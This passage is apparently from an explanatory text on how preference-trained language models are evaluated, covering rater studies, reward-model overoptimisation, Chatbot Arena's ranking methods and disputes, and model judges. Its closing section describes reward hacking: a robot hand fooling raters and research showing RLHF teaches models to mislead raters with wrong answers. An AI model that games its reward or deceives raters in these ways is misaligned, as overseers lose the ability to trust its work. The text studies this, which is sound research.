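Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *IDAT*, compared an automatic score with human choices for three agents from a 2022 competition. The agents follow typed instructions to build structures from coloured blocks in a world like Minecraft. They didn't learn from a reward model fitted to human preferences, but the comparison addresses the same question of whether an automatic score agrees with human judgement.

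The automatic score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's changes that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of the required changes that it made:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a task requires ten blocks and the agent places five, four of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. Each agent attempted 96 tasks twice. The human evaluation consisted of 45 paid assignments. In each assignment, a participant built the same structure with each of two unnamed agents and chose the better agent.

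| Agent | F1 | Comparisons won |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| MHB, the organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 (54%) |

Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between F1 and human preference, but warn that it may not generalise. Brain Agent came first on both measures, while MHB and MHB-Pegasus swapped places. MHB beat MHB-Pegasus in 9 of their 15 comparisons, and if the two were equally good, MHB would do at least that well 30% of the time. Chance explains Brain Agent's wins over each of the others just as easily. The study has too few comparisons to show whether F1 predicts what people prefer. Participants also had to pick a winner even when both agents performed very poorly, and none of the agents completed the structures.

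The participants' comments are more informative than the counts. They describe agents that ignored commands, chose the wrong colours or built in the wrong place. Brain Agent often partly followed the first instructions, then began acting at random. One participant asked for three blue blocks and got them, but facing the wrong way. When asked to fix this, the agent started building and destroying blocks haphazardly. The automatic test gives each agent a prepared starting position, so it doesn't show what happens when a person tries to correct the agent's own mistake.

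## Summaries and InstructGPT: raters' preferences against automatic metrics

Mohanty and colleagues had too few comparisons to show whether an automatic score predicts what people prefer. OpenAI collected far more when it applied preference training to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and published 64,832 human comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. Both projects remain among the clearest comparisons of raters' preferences with automatic metrics, although newer models have since overtaken the GPT-3-style models they used.

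### How OpenAI trained and checked its raters

In an earlier summarisation project, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, while the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues first compared summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few raters and then wrote instructions. New raters received paid training, during which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

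Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then recorded their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep checking agreement. The researchers dismissed the weakest raters.

On summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

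Independent mistakes would produce almost the same figures. If every rater and researcher picks the better summary 83% of the time, the probability that two of them agree is

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

and the majority of three raters would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like noise that more raters would average out. This calculation can't detect a bias that everyone shares, though, and a shared bias is quite likely when researchers select and train people to agree with them.

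### Raters compared with ROUGE

The usual automatic metric for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In one post, a woman forgot to give her boss her schedule, so she got no shifts that week. A model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week". This is false, and a rater gave the summary 3 out of 7. Counting shared words is a poor way to catch the mistake, because the summary uses much of the same vocabulary as a correct one.

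Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and measured how often different judges agreed with a rater. The table shows the results for two models with 6.7 billion parameters, one trained only to imitate reference summaries and the other also trained on preferences.

| Judge | Agreement on the imitation model's summaries | Agreement on the preference-trained model's summaries |
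|---|---:|---:|
| Another rater | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Summary length | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

ROUGE predicted the raters' choices no better than length did on the first set, and no better than chance on the second. Part of this drop came from harder comparisons, since the raters also agreed with each other less often on the second set. But the reward model still predicted their choices better than chance there.

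ROUGE also ranked the models differently than the raters did. Raters preferred a small preference-trained model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. The preference-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models. But on news articles, which were new to the models, the preference-trained models did better on both ROUGE and the raters' judgements.

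The reference summaries were sometimes poor. For news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. In 20 cases the researchers examined where the gap between the two was especially large, 13 references left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. A metric that rewards similarity to such references will penalise better summaries.

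The raters' preferences were partly due to length. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for this lowered their win rate against the reference summaries by about five percentage points. After this adjustment, the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

### Predicted and actual preference

The reward model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but it still wasn't safe to train on without limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models on an earlier version of the reward model, varying the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Raters then compared each model's summaries with the references. References had an average reward of 0, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a summary with a reward of 2 should beat a typical reference about 88% of the time.

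With light training, raters liked the summaries more, as predicted. With heavier training, the actual win rate fell further below the prediction, until higher reward scores went with worse summaries. The toy example with three outputs illustrated this overoptimisation. A heavily trained model wrote long, odd summaries that still conveyed the gist of the post.

Tests of the final reward model revealed some weaknesses. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model rated the new version above the original less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time. The model also rated a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about four cases out of ten.

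### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Measuring this curve precisely requires many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality, much as B-Pref uses a programmed reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from 90% of these labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

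They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and used its square root as the distance $d$:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimised model writes response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model does. If the optimised model is typically 55 times as likely as the starting model to write the responses it produces, the divergence is about 4 and $d$ is about 2.

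Gao and colleagues optimised the responses in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The average gold score, which starts at 0, followed a different formula for each:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ measures the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ measures how quickly that benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

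| Responses to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For 1,000 responses, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. It peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, which is 2 here, and then declines. The proxy score keeps rising because the response with the highest proxy score is always selected. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 responses and then tested it with up to 60,000. Its accuracy there is good evidence that it wasn't just fitted to the data afterwards.

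Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of the quality. Selecting for a high proxy score then delivers three-quarters of the gain that the proxy predicts:

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

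The gain is smaller than it looks but never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments was a similar failure.

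### Reading a rising reward score

Developers can tell from a rising reward score that the optimisation is working, but not whether the responses are still getting better. They can measure the distance $d$ without raters, so they could save versions of the model at several distances, pay for human comparisons of those versions, and keep the one that people like most.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

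Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that $k$ rounds of this would give an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

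The gold model isn't a reliable substitute for a person. On one test question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored a wrong answer above the right one. Choosing from ten responses, the proxy picked the correct answer, a sponge (gold score 0.48). Choosing from 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole (gold score 0.55). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

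Later studies found similar patterns with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a different formula, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In their account, performance can level off or decline beyond a certain point, so it is still unclear how best to describe the curve.

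### InstructGPT's win rates

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) went beyond summaries to the many kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers used this data to train three sizes of InstructGPT from GPT-3.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of how to respond, but InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

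The test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. Those customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts sent to GPT-3, and the results didn't change significantly.

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned only the tastes of particular raters. A second group, who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original raters. The researchers also divided raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

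These checks are good evidence that other contractors also prefer InstructGPT, but weaker evidence about the public, because the second group came from the same two hiring platforms.

### Benchmarks that fell, and a remedy

Preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, notably these four:

- SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension
- DROP, which tests reasoning about the contents of a paragraph
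- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text
- a test of translation from French to English

Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that a model trained to follow people's wishes loses some ability elsewhere. However, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, and about the same on two tests of social bias.

To reduce the losses, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training into the preference training:

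$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second part is larger when the model assigns a high probability to $z$, a passage from the original training text. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second part. Ouyang and colleagues report that the mixture greatly reduced the losses, and call the remaining losses minimal. The raters' preferences hardly changed.

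### Two readings of the disagreement

Ouyang and colleagues argue that public benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%, so training on benchmark-style tasks was a poor way to satisfy customers.

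The raters could also miss lost abilities. The mixed-in training raised the benchmark scores, yet the raters barely distinguished between the models with and without it. The mix of requests helps to explain this. Questions about a supplied text, the kind of task that SQuAD tests, made up 2.6% of customers' requests. If a model that won 85% of all comparisons began losing every one of these, its overall win rate would fall by only

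$$0.026 \times 85 \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is less than the three-point margin of error. Over 96% of the data was in English, so raters would rarely have noticed worse translation from French.

The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A company that wants a model for translation should give more weight to the translation benchmark, even if raters like the model's other responses. The raters' preferences are a better guide for someone who wants help writing a story, because the translation benchmark is little evidence of how well a model does that.

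### Whose preferences the win rates measure

Contractors, rather than InstructGPT's customers, judged the responses. They read each prompt and guessed what its writer wanted, following written instructions. Under these instructions, raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The win rates therefore depend on OpenAI's priorities as well as the raters' tastes. Later experiments showed that raters can also miss mistakes in fluent text.

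The customers were also a particular group. Their prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, rather than from finished products. Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

The summarisation project had similar limits. Of the 21 raters who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that developers should hire raters from the groups the model will affect for tasks on which people disagree about good behaviour.

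### Costs and reporting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of ability. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing preference data to get the largest gain in alignment with the least forgetting. The loss doesn't seem inevitable, since the model in *Where and What to Reward?* kept its gains in mathematics. But the mixed training of current models makes it hard to isolate the loss caused by preference training alone.

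*The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for another drawback of training, which is that it makes a model's responses more alike. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. If training makes the answers more alike, the model may look more certain than it should.

Lambert reports that Arena, the public voting site, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell human preference comparisons to companies. Developers also test models on their own users, and Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT displayed responses from two trial models side by side.

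Companies usually keep their instructions to paid raters secret. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT's raters but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He adds that outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects what its raters were told to reward, because companies keep their training data private. Without the instructions, readers also can't tell how much a published win rate depends on accuracy, tone or length.

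## Chatbot Arena: public votes turned into a ranking

Unlike OpenAI's raters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, get no written instructions about what makes a response good. LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. It later became LMArena and then, as Lambert notes, Arena. Like other test results for recent chatbots, its ranking reflects all of a model's training.

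### From votes to scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor writes any prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one model, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

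The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. It reports scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Leaving ties aside, a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A lead of 10 points gives 51%, and 200 points gives 76%. This is the reward model's formula in different units. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result, unlike in TrueSkill, the system BASALT used.

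A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Suppose three models score 1300, 1292 and 1270, each with a confidence interval of plus or minus 8 points. The intervals of the top two overlap, so both rank first, and the model scoring 1270 ranks third.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the site the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation". The phrase fits a single vote, because visitors choose both the question and the criteria. Chiang and colleagues left out a grading rubric because it would be hard to get so many people to apply one consistently. The rest of the procedure is standardised. Another team could recalculate the ranking from the published votes, but it couldn't put the same questions to the same people.

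### How far to trust the votes

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a random sample of the same battles. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, looking up facts when necessary.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Visitors' agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other | Win rate from visitors | Win rate from each expert |
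|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B | 73%, 78% | 90% | 81% | 89%, 87% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74%, 83% | 79% | 76% | 83%, 89% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its opponents. If visitors favour it 81% of the time and an expert 89% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree on

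$$0.81 \times 0.89 + 0.19 \times 0.11 \approx 74\%$$

of the pairs. The lowest figure in the table is no better than that. The other three comparisons with visitors are roughly 5 to 12 points above the equivalent baseline.

The win rates support the order of the models better than the distances between them. Visitors and experts both put GPT-4-Turbo ahead of Llama-2-13B, but the visitors' votes imply a lead of about 250 points and the experts' votes imply 330 to 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

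A few votes can change the order of closely ranked models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a far weaker model. Such upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls on a model's score by the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen wins. The two versions must have been almost tied, which overlapping confidence intervals would have shown.

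Deliberate manipulation takes more votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank in an offline copy of the site's data.

The meaning of a vote may also change from one year to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who visits the site can't fully explain the increase. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

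This supports Arena's choice to rank models by comparisons. It also means developers can't use the share of satisfied visitors to track progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period as at the start.

### Long answers, lists and bold text

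Arena's voters may like an answer partly because of how it looks. The site's operators published a correction, called style control, in August 2024. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta \cdot z)}}$$

Here $\xi$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists the differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\beta$ holds the estimated effect of each. The fit estimates $\beta$ from all the models, so a model gets less credit for a win that its formatting would predict. On Chatbot Arena, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up.

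Other arenas show similar effects. *RSI Arena* (2026) used 795 votes to rank ten models. Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208, which lowers the best model's expected win rate against the worst from 89% to 77%. Lists and bold text had larger effects than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French arena. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning, but long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the separate effects of length and formatting are hard to estimate.

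It is also hard to say how much of this is bias. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain something the shorter one left out. If better models also format their answers better, style control will remove some real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which positions depend on style, without claiming that either ranking is correct.

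The way people vote may also affect whether they favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), people judged short role-playing answers against detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the median difference in length was three tokens (words or parts of words), so voters had little difference in length to respond to.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

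In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this puzzled users, who found it no better than lower-ranked models. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one available to users. Arena later ranked the released version 32nd.

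Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Developers could try several versions under invented names and publish the score of only one. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

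Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. If $N$ variants have the same average quality, the expected score of the best one is roughly

$$\text{average} + c_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is how much the variants truly differ in the eyes of voters, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the random error in their scores, and $c_N$ grows slowly with $N$. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With about 2,000 votes per model, the random error is around 5 points. The best of 27 identical variants would therefore appear about 10 points better than it is, and fresh votes would remove the advantage.

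Now suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest-scoring of the 27 will be about 32 points above the average, and about 28 of those points will remain no matter how many new votes come in.

The dispute over the size of the effect is mostly about $\sigma_{\text{real}}$. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In its reply, Arena objects that these numbers follow from an arbitrary choice of variance. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That is close to what the formula gives for random error alone, so the estimate probably leaves out the lasting gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer.

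Singh and colleagues also tested the site by submitting two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replies, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. A 17-point gap between identical models is well within chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although two versions are too few to estimate how much variants usually differ.

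Arena's operators regard the lasting gain as a benefit. The Decoder quotes them as saying that it is positive if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for users who share the voters' preferences. But such testing makes the ranking a less fair comparison of developers, since a company that enters 27 variants can overtake a company that enters only one, even if the second company's models are better on average.

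### Votes as training data

Each battle also gives the developers of the two models a real prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and says that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues give for fully open-source models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

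To measure how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---:|---:|---:|
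| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data helped a great deal on prompts like those in the training set but not at all on MMLU. Arena replies that the experiment doesn't show a gain on the site, because no people voted in it. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard scores and Arena's ranking. Such a correlation can break down once developers train for the test, as it did when DeepMind trained agents on its scripted tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a model can gain from Arena's data, but not of how many points it would gain among voters.

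Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

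Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models. It also said it would mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The label addresses random error but not the lasting advantage of choosing among many variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants and the publication of every score.

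### Model judges as a substitute for votes

A developer who wants feedback within an hour can use a language model as the judge instead of waiting for thousands of votes. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with visitors 76% of the time and with experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as visitors agreed with experts.

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, uses a language model as a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge tends to favour long answers, so developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. If quality contributes 0.2 to the prediction and length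 0.6, the raw win rate is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%, and the corrected one is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 55%.

Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also tend to favour long answers, so the improvement suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured them even more strongly.

A judge can reach such high correlations while making many wrong choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human votes on battles between 20 strong models. GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, picked the same answer as the voter only 68% of the time, yet its ranking of the models correlated at 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Individual errors largely cancel out in a ranking, as they did with the network that DeepMind trained to replace its raters, but they don't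 cancel out when a developer uses the judge to inspect single answers.

The instructions also affect how accurately a model judges answers. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude 3.5 chose the correct one 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's instructions and 59% with AlpacaEval's.

### Predicting which reward model will work

Similarly, developers want to know which reward model will produce the best agent without training an agent on each one. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and tested it against real votes.

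1. They took nine popular reward models and had each one score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. For every prompt, they paired the answer with the highest score with another answer from lower down the reward model's ranking.
3. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.
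4. They put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three untrained baselines, and collected 12,190 votes.

The original Llama model scored 1,178, and the models trained from it scored between 1,172 and 1,216. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. A reward model's size was a poor guide to the resulting score, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest score, while one with 7 billion led to a score of 1,204.

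Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements of the reward models that would have predicted these results. The best was accuracy, or how often a reward model picked the same answer as a human voter, which had a correlation of about 0.77 with the final scores. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots barely predicted the final scores. A reward model's score on its weakest kinds of prompts predicted them better than its average score did, perhaps because an agent can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on RewardBench, the leading benchmark at the time, were negatively correlated with the votes.

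With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measurements and reported the best, which inflates the result just as choosing the best of many variants does. The negative result for RewardBench is uncertain too, because they chose reward models that already did well on it, and a real relationship can easily disappear within such a narrow range. Both the accuracy test and the final scores came from Arena's votes, so a reward model that favours the same style as the voters would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled scores, the correlations for human preference accuracy fell slightly, while those for picking correct answers didn't change.

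*RewardBench 2* (2025) trained models with PPO instead of DPO and found that benchmark scores were useful only for ruling out weak reward models. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. A high-scoring reward model often failed to help if it was built from a different starting model than the agent. So a developer may need to test a reward model with the particular agent it will train.

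*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats every error as equally harmful. For example, a wrong score for an answer the agent never writes can't affect its training. This may also help explain why Tien and colleagues' robots failed with reward models that were over 90% accurate.

Training an agent isn't a conclusive test of a reward model either, because a good reward model can look bad if the training is unstable, as Wang, Ou and colleagues pointed out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* at a 2026 conference. They instead build a series of steadily better agents from recordings of expert behaviour and check whether the reward model ranks them in the right order. This worked better than earlier measures in a grid world and a simulated control task. However, the method assumes that the preferred recordings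 come from an expert, which is doubtful for chatbots, where the preferred answer may only be the less bad of two.

### What the ranking is used for in 2026

Arena sells comparisons to companies, presumably including some whose models it ranks. This gives it money for more testing but also a reason to keep large developers happy, which makes published data and rules more important.

Researchers still use votes because votes cover questions that no fixed test contains. *RSI Arena* reports a correlation of 0.73 between human ratings and progress on a broad set of benchmarks, but correlations of 0.10 and −0.30 for two competition mathematics tests. With ten models, neither of the mathematics correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The model that scored best on one of the mathematics tests tended to give people short or forced answers.

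*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that votes reward apparent helpfulness but do little to ensure accuracy, honesty or safety. Voters can also reward flattery, which became a serious problem for OpenAI in 2025. The voters are also a particular group. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations from the site that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A company choosing a model for its customers would do better to run the same kind of blind comparison on its customers' questions.

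## When training teaches a model to convince its raters

Preference training rewards behaviour that raters approve of, so an agent can earn reward by doing a task or by appearing to do it. In an early example that OpenAI published in 2017, a simulated robot hand moved in front of the camera instead of grasping the object.

The raters judged only the picture, so two situations that looked the same earned the same reward, and training favoured the easier one. Suppose a real attempt at grasping succeeds 40% of the time and looks wrong when it fails, while a hand held in front of the camera looks like a grasp 90% of the time. An agent that maximises approval will hold its hand in front of the camera, even if its raters are careful and always agree.

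OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the raters lacked. Mistakes in a written answer are harder to notice, because the rater has to know the right answer or look it up.

### Tasks with a hidden answer key

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes language models better at convincing raters that wrong answers are correct. They used two tasks with answer keys, which they did not show to the raters.

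In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

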